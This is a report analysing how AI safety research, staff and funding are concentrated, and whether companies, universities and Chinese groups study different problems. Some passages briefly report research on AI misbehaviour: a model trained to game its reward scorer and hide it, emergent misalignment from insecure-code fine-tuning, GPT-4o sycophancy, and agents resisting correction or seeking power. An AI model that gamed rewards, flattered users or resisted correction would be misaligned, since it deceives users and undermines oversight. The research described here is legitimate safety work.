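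The field is much less concentrated by organisation, and no small group of labs dominates its output or its highly cited work. The newest edition covers about 56,000 articles, if 11,829 are 21 per cent of the total. Carnegie Mellon University, the most prolific organisation, has authors on 646 of them, or little more than 1 per cent. The ten most prolific organisations account for at most 8 per cent of all articles. Highly cited articles are more concentrated, but the ten organisations with the most of them still account for at most 18 per cent. The 8 and 18 per cent figures are upper limits because some articles have authors at several of these organisations.

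A country's share also varies by topic. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citation links. The United States published the most on both robustness and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second, and China trailed by much more than it did in robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's privacy law may have encouraged European work on interpretability, since it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The data end before chatbots became popular, so they don't show current shares, but they suggest that a country's laws can influence what its researchers study.

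### Research on bias

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) counts each paper only under its first author's country, which avoids counting a paper for several countries. It covers 692 papers on bias in AI, almost all published since 2015. The researchers searched several academic databases and the proceedings of the main fairness conference, followed citations, and screened the results by hand.

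Researchers at American institutions were first authors of 337 papers, or 48.7 per cent. China had 51, Britain 47 and Germany 39. These counts give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,500, the same as if four countries had equal shares. At least one author was at an American institution on 389 papers, or 56 per cent.

Shrestha and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to study income inequality. It is 0 if every holder has the same amount and close to 1 if one of many holders has everything. The coefficient for first-authored papers was 0.78 across the 52 countries that contributed any. Among institutions, it was 0.59 when they counted all authors and 0.39 when they counted only first authors.

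The low figure for institutions needs careful interpretation, because the Gini coefficient measures inequality only among participants, however few they are. If two labs split a field equally, its Gini is 0 but its HHI is 5,000. Here, the 692 papers had first authors from 369 institutions, fewer than two papers each on average, which leaves little room for inequality. The calculation also excludes countries and institutions that published nothing.

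General work on fairness was the most concentrated by country, and it produces many of the definitions and tests that researchers later apply to medicine, language models and other areas. Americans were first authors of 58.3 per cent of these papers, compared with 45.2 per cent of those on health. If the general methods rest on American assumptions, a hospital study in another country may inherit them, though Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish this.

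Research on small topics may depend on a few people. The corpus has 38 papers on fairness in graph-based methods, which analyse networks of connections such as friendships. The University of Virginia produced three-quarters of the leading institutions' first-authored papers on this topic, so much of the work could end if one research group left.

Co-authorship was also concentrated around the United States. In a network of 2,502 authors, the most common partnership was between the United States and Britain, with 29 joint papers, followed by American partnerships with Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). Countries in the Global South barely appeared. A new lab with mainly American partners may also adopt their choice of research problems.

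The median paper had 9 citations, while the mean was 93.5 because a few papers had thousands. Across the 11 countries with enough papers to compare, a country's output had no clear relationship to its median number of citations. The median was 13 for American papers and 21 for Canadian ones. This is compatible with the large American share of the most-cited safety articles, because a country can produce many highly cited papers and still have a modest median.

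The corpus comes mostly from English-language databases that cover rich countries best, so some of the measured concentration is due to the search. Shrestha and colleagues think wider coverage might shrink the imbalance but is unlikely to reverse it.

### Staff

Papers are a poor measure of work inside companies, where people may test models all year without publishing anything. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) tried to count the people doing safety work. According to the version in Mint, the companies refused to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent of more than 11,000 employees.

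Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows, people who report software flaws for rewards, and staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". It probably still missed people who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose main job is to reduce risks. Safety staff are hard to count when engineers divide their time between safety and other work. But the companies know far more about their staff than Glass.ai does, and they could publish their own count and define who qualifies.

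*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* looked beyond the companies. It identified organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated their full-time staff from their websites. It found about 620 people doing technical safety research at 68 active organisations, and another 489 working on policy, advocacy and similar tasks at 45 organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute had the largest technical staff, with 50 people, or 8 per cent of the technical total. The listed numbers give an HHI of a little over 300, equivalent to about 30 organisations of equal size.

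The two estimates differ widely for the companies they both cover. The field survey counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, a third of the Glass.ai figure, and only 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, or 14 per cent of the field. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's 373, which includes staff at xAI, raises the companies' share to about 41 per cent. That is probably too high, because it combines a broad count of company staff with a narrow count of everyone else. The companies' share of safety staff could plausibly be anywhere between 14 and 41 per cent.

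Critics also pointed out that the survey counts people at organisations known for AI safety, and so misses many academics who do similar work under another name. It has an obvious gap in China, where its technical list includes only one group, with ten people at Peking University, although Chinese authors appear on 12 per cent of the observatory's safety articles. A fuller count would probably show a larger field spread across more institutions and countries.

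### Safety's share of company research

Another approach is to measure how much of each company's published research concerns safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then had a language model classify them by title. The estimated safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023.

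That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Finke's margins of error overlap or nearly do, and he warns that his measure may not reflect what he wanted to know. It counts a short announcement the same as a paper that took a team a year. The DeepMind papers come from a general index, while the other two companies' work comes from posts they chose to display on their websites. A reader also noticed that the search had missed Anthropic's separate alignment site, and Finke agreed to correct this in a later version.

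A more serious problem is that companies keep some of their research secret. Another commenter argued that frontier developers rarely publish research that makes their best language models more capable, but are more willing to publish safety work. A company could therefore raise safety's share of its published research by keeping more of its other research secret. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The analysis is a useful record of what companies choose to publish, but it can't show how they divide their staff or computing power.

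### Money

Independent safety groups depend heavily on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from one organisation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes money mainly for Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated guide for applicants and donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, or 72 per cent of the roughly $554 million from all listed funders. Longview Philanthropy was second with $60 million. These figures give an HHI of about 5,400, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders.

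Many of the estimates are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passed it to another. The figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants. The list also leaves out government grants and company spending on in-house safety teams, so 72 per cent is a share of philanthropy, not of all safety spending.

Concentration may fall in 2026 even as Coefficient Giving grows. The bulletin's forecasts are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share would then drop to about 56 per cent and the HHI to about 3,800. However, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the new funder would not be financially independent of the frontier developers.

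Coefficient Giving also influences money it doesn't control. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Two donors who take the same advice may support the same projects, but the HHI would still count them as separate.

A dominant funder can narrow a field without giving orders. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. A group that couldn't replace its main funder has a strong reason to propose work the funder already likes. If the funder's staff misjudge a topic, researchers may have nobody else to ask for money, and new groups will see that the funding is for other topics. The field can then have dozens of organisations working on a small range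 of problems. It also becomes vulnerable to a scandal or a loss of wealth at a single funder, as charities discovered when the FTX Foundation collapsed.

One possible example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in …*, reported that the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, considered most of this work below its standard for funding. In the 2025 staff survey, the active groups in this category have eight people in total. The funder may have held the topic back, or it may have reached the same unfavourable view as most researchers. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar projects with and without funding.

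Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It adds that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. A dollar from another donor may allow Coefficient Giving to give these grantees another dollar, so a small funder can have more influence than its share suggests. But a group that finds no other donor may have to stay small even if Coefficient Giving likes its work.

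More funders would also bring risks. Suppose each funder independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. With one funder, the project has a 10 per cent chance of support, but with five, the chance that at least one will fund it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Having more funders also helps unusual projects that deserve support. If each funder has a 50 per cent chance of recognising such a project, having five funders instead of one raises its chance of support from 50 to 97 per cent.

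Both calculations assume that funders judge independently, which is less likely if they hire from the same small circle. Lewars considers this objection but thinks new funders could find plenty of able people with different views outside that circle. He expects the new funders to make worse grants at first and duplicate some work, but he still favours having a handful of large funders who consult each other. He believes they could stop most harmful projects without giving one organisation the final say. He acknowledges an interest in the outcome, because he advises donors and manages a fund.

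### Safety research compared with compute

Concentration varies more from one measure to another in safety research than in computing power.

| What is counted | Period | Largest holder | Its share (%) | HHI (calculated here) | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles, by country | 2019–2024 | United States | 21 | Not valid, shares overlap | – |
| Bias papers, by first author's country | 2015–2026 | United States | 49 | about 2,500 | 4 |
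| Technical safety staff, by organisation | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 | just over 300 | about 30 |
| Safety philanthropy, by funder | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 72 | about 5,400 | 1.9 |
| AI supercomputer performance, by country | March 2025 | United States | 75 | about 5,900 | 1.7 |
| AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | Google | 25 | 1,200–1,500 | 7–8 |

Safety papers are less concentrated by country than supercomputers, mainly because many countries outside the United States and China publish some. The American lead over China is about five to one in supercomputer performance, less than two to one in safety articles, and more than six to one in bias papers.

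The contrast is sharper among organisations. Staff at the known safety groups are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 30 employers, while AI chips are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among seven or eight owners. Even if the companies employ 41 per cent of technical safety staff, most of these researchers work elsewhere. There is no general shortage of separate safety groups, although very few may work on any particular problem.

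Philanthropic funding is nearly as concentrated among funders as supercomputing power is among countries, and its concentration would be much cheaper to reduce. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $1 billion in 2026, a fiftieth of what OpenAI has committed to compute that year. A second funder of that size could give independent researchers a much wider choice of projects, but it could buy only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the frontier developers use.

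## Whether companies and universities study different safety problems

More money for independent researchers would widen the range of safety research only if they chose problems that companies neglect. The most direct evidence comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares publications by five large AI companies and six American universities. Universities do far more work on bias and slightly more on the use of AI in risky areas such as medicine, but neither group does much research on what happens once people start using a system.

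### Sorting the papers

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with a term such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research and blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its work. The full collection has 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

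About half of these papers contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "trust". A language model then checked the titles and abstracts of that half and accepted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. It sorted these into eight categories: testing and evaluation; alignment before release; risks after release, such as addictive or manipulative products; ethics and bias; the safety of AI agents; interpretability and transparency; policy and governance; and privacy and security.

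Each paper could have only one category, so a test of whether a chatbot is racist might count as testing or as bias research, but not both. Strauss and colleagues noticed that the model had put several papers on sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users) under alignment, although their definition of risks after release mentions sycophancy. A low count in one category may therefore partly reflect how the model classified papers that fit more than one.

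Many of the papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, regardless of who led the work. For example, a paper with 120 citations might have three authors at Anthropic, one at Stanford and two at a university outside the sample. Anthropic would receive half a paper and 60 citations, Stanford would receive a sixth of a paper and 20 citations, and the remaining third would not be counted. This method reduces the number of safety papers from 795 to 438 for the universities and from 383 to 255 for the companies.

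Safety papers made up about an eighth of universities' generative AI papers and a sixth of companies', based on adjusted totals of 3,578 and 1,527. Another table has lower adjusted totals, 3,140 and 1,272. These are labeled as covering all research but appear to leave out the safety papers, since the differences, 438 and 255, are exactly the numbers of safety papers. The higher totals are therefore the right ones for calculating shares. The same error would explain why the unadjusted totals add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of 9,439.

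### What each sector studies

Companies concentrated their safety research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their work on both grew quickly. They published little on policy or on risks after release in any year. Their research on the safety of AI agents was scarce, even though agents were becoming a popular product.

Universities stand out most in the ethics and bias category. Strauss and colleagues' detailed results show that such work is far more prominent at universities and that companies' interest has declined. The results do not support the stronger claim in their summary that only academic researchers now pay attention to it. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be corrected in training, while academics look for systematic errors that disadvantage particular groups. Some company work on bias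 may therefore be counted in the alignment category.

Bias can arise before a system is released as well as during its use. Strauss and colleagues treat it as a deployment-stage issue, but they also trace it to a model's training data and parameters, which exist before release. Researchers can find some biases in a laboratory and others only by watching how a hospital or an employer uses the system. The shortage of company research on bias is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect deployment in general.

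Company papers are cited far more than university papers. After the adjustment for authorship, the companies' generative AI papers had 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper, and the universities' had 78,858, or 22 per paper. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453, more than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, mainly for papers on alignment and testing.

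A single paper can change these totals substantially. The data omit about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Citations also exaggerate companies' influence over which topics researchers choose, since researchers often cite a company's paper only because they used its model. Still, if other groups take their methods from the most-cited papers, companies influence research well beyond their own staff.

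All six universities and all five companies are American, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The sample therefore cannot show whether a lab in Nairobi or Seoul would choose different problems. It doesn't represent American universities either, since these six have some of the most AI talent and are among the closest to the companies.

### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words connected with high-risk uses and problems. They found 217 matching papers from universities (6 per cent of the universities' output) and 67 from companies (4 per cent of theirs). At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93, only 26 more in over five years.

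| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Also about safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 26 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 38 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 55 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 38 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 28 |
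| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 85 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 94 |

The universities' lead comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. In the other five subjects combined, companies published at a slightly higher rate because they wrote twice as often about false statements and coding errors. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on how services moderate and filter content.

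Most of the papers on medicine and finance are not about safety. A paper on predicting share prices with a language model would count under finance even if it never mentioned a risk. The percentages in the last column combine universities and companies. If they hold for each separately, a rough calculation gives about 82 university papers and 32 company papers that deal with both safety and a high-risk subject. These make up 2.3 per cent of the universities' whole output and 2.1 per cent of the companies', so most of the gap disappears. They make up 19 and 12 per cent of safety papers alone, a wider gap, because companies devote more of their output to safety.

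The results also depend on the search words. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentions only doctors and patients would not count. Each row has so few papers that missing a handful could change a comparison.

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, makes the much stronger claim that 96 per cent of company safety research stops before a system's release. That figure is wrong because the 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, and because a paper without any of the search words does not necessarily concern a system before release. Strauss and colleagues separately used two language models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation. The models classified roughly 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantively with systems in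 use, with a similar split in both sectors.

### Safety research at three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked more closely at alignment and related work. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or whose first author listed one of these companies as an employer. They kept 80 papers on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each by hand to one of eleven approaches.

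| Approach | What researchers do | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Improve how people's judgements guide training | 31 | 39 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers | 19 | 24 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 | 13 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11 |
| Power-seeking | Study whether models try to gain power | 3 | 4 |
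| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 | 3 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Train models to show a fault, then test remedies on them | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact | 0 | 0 |
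| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. The HHI for topics is about 2,400, roughly what it would be if the research were split equally among four topics. The index depends on how topics are categorized, and would fall if human feedback were split into separate techniques. Delaney and colleagues excluded work on fixing systems already in use, so their count cannot confirm that companies neglect the safety of deployed systems.

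Delaney and colleagues then asked which of the neglected approaches companies had reason to take up. A company might do safety research to protect its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. They did not expect companies' incentives to grow much for model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and warned that these areas might progress slowly without outside funding or effort. They left control off this list even though they had found no papers on it, so their forecast was not based only on low paper counts.

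**Model organisms.** This prediction soon proved wrong at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim, and three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only query the model and had no access to its parameters or training data.

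Outside researchers also used the method. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues, from several non-profit groups and universities, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers didn't need their own frontier model because OpenAI lets customers train some of its models further for a fee.

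The prediction held up better for multi-agent safety, at least until March 2025, since the companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample had published little on agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, did much to define the field. It published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond, Chan and colleagues divided the dangers into conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate. The paper mainly describes the problem, and many of the experiments it calls for remained to be done.

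Much of the new work on AI that is safe by design came from outside the companies, as Delaney and colleagues had hoped. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop such AI, and a British government agency funds research on mathematical guarantees of safety. More people are now working on the approach because of these projects, but it is not yet clear from them that it can produce a competitive system.

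Examples like these show who entered an area, but measuring how far the balance of company research has shifted would require a new count under the same rules as the first. Outside funders should still be careful about predicting which problems companies will neglect. A donor who had paid for model organisms research because they believed no company would work on it would soon have found Anthropic working on the same problem, with better access to frontier models.

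### Safety and ethics as separate fields

The divide over bias also separates two research communities. Researchers in AI safety worry mainly about misuse, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, while those in AI ethics concentrate on accountability and on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination. Both communities have members in companies and in universities.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They assigned each author to a field based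 on the papers that author had written. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

If these researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a single field. But part of the difference between that figure and the observed share comes from the study's method. Two people who write two safety papers together are both labeled safety researchers because of those papers, and the study then counts their partnership as evidence that safety researchers tend to work with each other.

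The treatment of mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers, matters even more. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. These figures give an overall 83.1 per cent only if every collaboration is within or between the two fields, with no third, mixed group. The calculation therefore appears either to assign each mixed author to one field or to leave them all out, which would omit the people most likely to connect the fields.

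Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. For the top 5 per cent, it was 88.1 per cent with the real labels and 86.4 per cent with shuffled ones. Most of this dependence is therefore a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everyone. The separation is clearer in the share of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps of co-authorship, which was 16.9 per cent with the real labels and 21.5 per cent with shuffled ones.

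Safety and ethics research also examine different evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. About 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measures. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race.

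Some of this contrast comes from Silva's definitions. Silva defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, including discrimination, and safety as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. The figures therefore show that the fast-growing part of the field pays little attention to race, not that nobody studies it. Silva adds that most frontier developers' safety frameworks, which specify when a dangerous ability requires extra safeguards, have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

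*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used a broader definition of safety and found a very different mix of problems. It reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through two large academic databases and by following citations from 11 influential papers, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. The next largest were lack of monitoring and then badly specified systems. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

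In their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering and should not be identified with existential risk. That result is partly due to their search terms, which included variants of "robust" as well as "safe" and "align". The search also ended in November 2023 and largely left out preprints and company publications, where much alignment research appears. Even so, the review is a useful correction to studies of the most prominent labs. Many engineers work on reliability problems that matter in hospitals or factories, and they publish in journals that alignment researchers may seldom read.

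### Why the sectors differ

Concern that companies narrow AI research predates ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020) examined AI preprints and found a sharp turn towards deep learning for images and language, while several measures of the field's diversity stagnated. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), a later assessment of ways to count AI research, Klinger and colleagues argued that concentration in a small group of private firms was locking the field into a few techniques and drawing investment away from others, including ethical and environmental applications. The language models that followed show that the favoured techniques were very productive, but not what the neglected ones could have achieved with similar investment.

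Commercial incentives are the most common explanation for the current pattern. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions and get facts right, which fits companies' heavy investment in human feedback and their interest in accuracy. Companies also have a reason not to publish evidence that a product is addictive or gives bad medical advice, since plaintiffs could use it against them. By early 2025, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and Character.ai faced claims that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

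Other facts fit this explanation less well. Interpretability was the second most common approach at the three companies, although it does less than human feedback to make a chatbot useful. Anthropic's work on model organisms is also hard to explain as product development. Many alignment researchers worry about catastrophic risks, which may explain both kinds of work. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, the peer-reviewed version of their study, cite both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk as reasons companies turned away from research on deployment. Alignment research can serve both motives, so counting alignment papers cannot separate them.

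An incident at OpenAI in 2025 shows how hard it is to identify a motive. After an update to GPT-4o, users complained that the model agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI admitted that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before releasing the update, and had trusted favourable results from user trials over the doubts of expert testers. The AI Disclosures Project blames the race for market share, while Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought it was an honest technical mistake. Anthropic's researchers had published a study of sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI had done research on related questions but had not made it part of its release process, so a shortage of research was not the main problem.

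Access to data explains the limits of university research better than it explains the difference between the sectors. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and when safeguards fail, while outsiders have to rely on press reports, incident databases and a few published collections of chats. Yet companies publish slightly less about systems in use than universities do, the opposite of what we would expect if access decided what people study. Limited access does restrict the work of academics, who can test a chatbot on invented medical questions but cannot easily find out how often real patients follow its bad advice. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose that companies give vetted researchers access to usage records in a form that protects users' privacy, with legal protection for both the researchers and the companies.

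Access to the models has similar effects. In the experiment with the hidden objective, the only team to fail was the one limited to sending the model requests. A university with that level of access might reasonably avoid such problems. It can still study how smaller open-weight models work internally, which is one reason Delaney and colleagues think academics are well placed to do interpretability research.

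Researchers also move between companies and universities, so a change in the number working on a topic at each doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's interests have changed. If ten alignment researchers left Berkeley for Anthropic and continued the same projects, company research on alignment would rise and university research on it would fall, although nobody had changed topic. Strauss and colleagues note that researchers constantly move in both directions, but they didn't track individuals. What researchers study may also affect whether they stay at a company. In 2020, Google and Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, parted ways after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Silva writes that Google fired her because of the paper, while Google maintained that she had resigned.

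Selective publication may distort the comparison most of all, because every study described here counts only published work. Companies may keep a safety technique secret to preserve a commercial advantage or to avoid teaching attackers how to defeat it, or they may just not write it up. Delaney and colleagues point out that these reasons vary by topic. Interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, but some research on attacks against models is not. DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the *Financial Times* reported that it was holding back research to protect its competitive position. Strauss and colleagues also exclude system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. A company that tests every model for bias but publishes the results only in system cards would appear in their count to do no research on bias.

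These studies can't show which explanation matters most. Companies and universities differ in their aims, data, computing power, staff and publication rules, and no study varied one of these while holding the others constant. Even a complete list of every lab's projects, including unpublished ones, would not separate the effects of these differences.

Following the same researchers over time would provide better evidence. If those who join a company switch from studying bias to studying alignment soon after they arrive, while similar colleagues who stay at the university do not, the company's incentives or resources probably changed their choice. If they switched before they left the university, the company hired people who already had the interests it wanted. A company could also give usage records to some qualified applicants chosen by lottery and compare their later work with that of the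 applicants not chosen. Economists have used similar designs to study access in other sciences.

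## What Chinese developers have added to safety research

Strauss and colleagues looked only at American institutions, so China is the best available test of whether developers elsewhere choose different safety problems. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Stanford researchers list more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish high-performance models, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). These developers answer to a different government from their American rivals, and Chinese safety researchers have different funders.

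So far, Chinese groups have mostly worked on safety problems that Western researchers were already studying. Chinese regulation has led to a few distinctive tests. Chinese companies published very little about the safety of their own models until late 2026. Their largest contribution may be the models, which researchers anywhere can download and experiment on.

### Research papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety and governance organisation, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which concerns the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. In its July 2026 report, it counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gave an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. Concordia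 AI's count of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two editions.

The comparison is rough because a single month may be unusually busy, for example because of a conference deadline, and Concordia AI may have changed its rules for including papers or naming key groups. Still, the monthly count has almost quadrupled in two years, which is too large an increase to come from one busy month alone.

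The count also uses a narrow definition of safety. Using a much wider one, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted an average of more than 90 Chinese articles a month from 2019 to 2024, when the field was smaller.

Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities. At most eight belong to companies, and probably fewer, since some of the remaining groups are at state institutes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Much of the growth therefore seems to have come from academics who do not build frontier models. The success of DeepSeek and its rivals may have encouraged them by drawing students to the subject or supplying models to study. But Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, and a count of safety papers alone cannot show whether safety's share of it has risen.

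### What Chinese groups study

Concordia AI's 2024 report highlighted work on unlearning, on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. Its newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) added papers on superalignment, the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers. A later issue covered research on making protein models safe and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

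Most of these topics would fit into the eleven approaches in Delaney and colleagues' study. Unlearning and power-seeking were small categories there, so Chinese groups may have strengthened areas in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done little work. But the papers highlighted in a report are not a representative sample. Concordia AI writes in English for foreign readers and may choose papers they will recognise as safety research. A count limited to established frontier risks would also leave out Chinese work on an entirely new problem.

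Shanghai AI Laboratory has carried out one of the largest Chinese evaluations, testing about 20 Chinese and Western language models and reporting the results in an assessment of roughly 100 pages. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concluded that the laboratory's choice of risks and its results were similar to those of Western researchers. This agreement is useful because it comes from a second team that tested models from both countries. But a team that works from a familiar list of risks may also overlook risks that aren't on it.

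The laboratory has unusual influence within China because its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the country's main body for cybersecurity and AI standards. The vice-chairs come from state testing centres, a government think tank and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. His position gives the laboratory a more direct way to get its tests into national standards than most university groups have anywhere. It also gives one institution a lot of influence over what Chinese companies measure.

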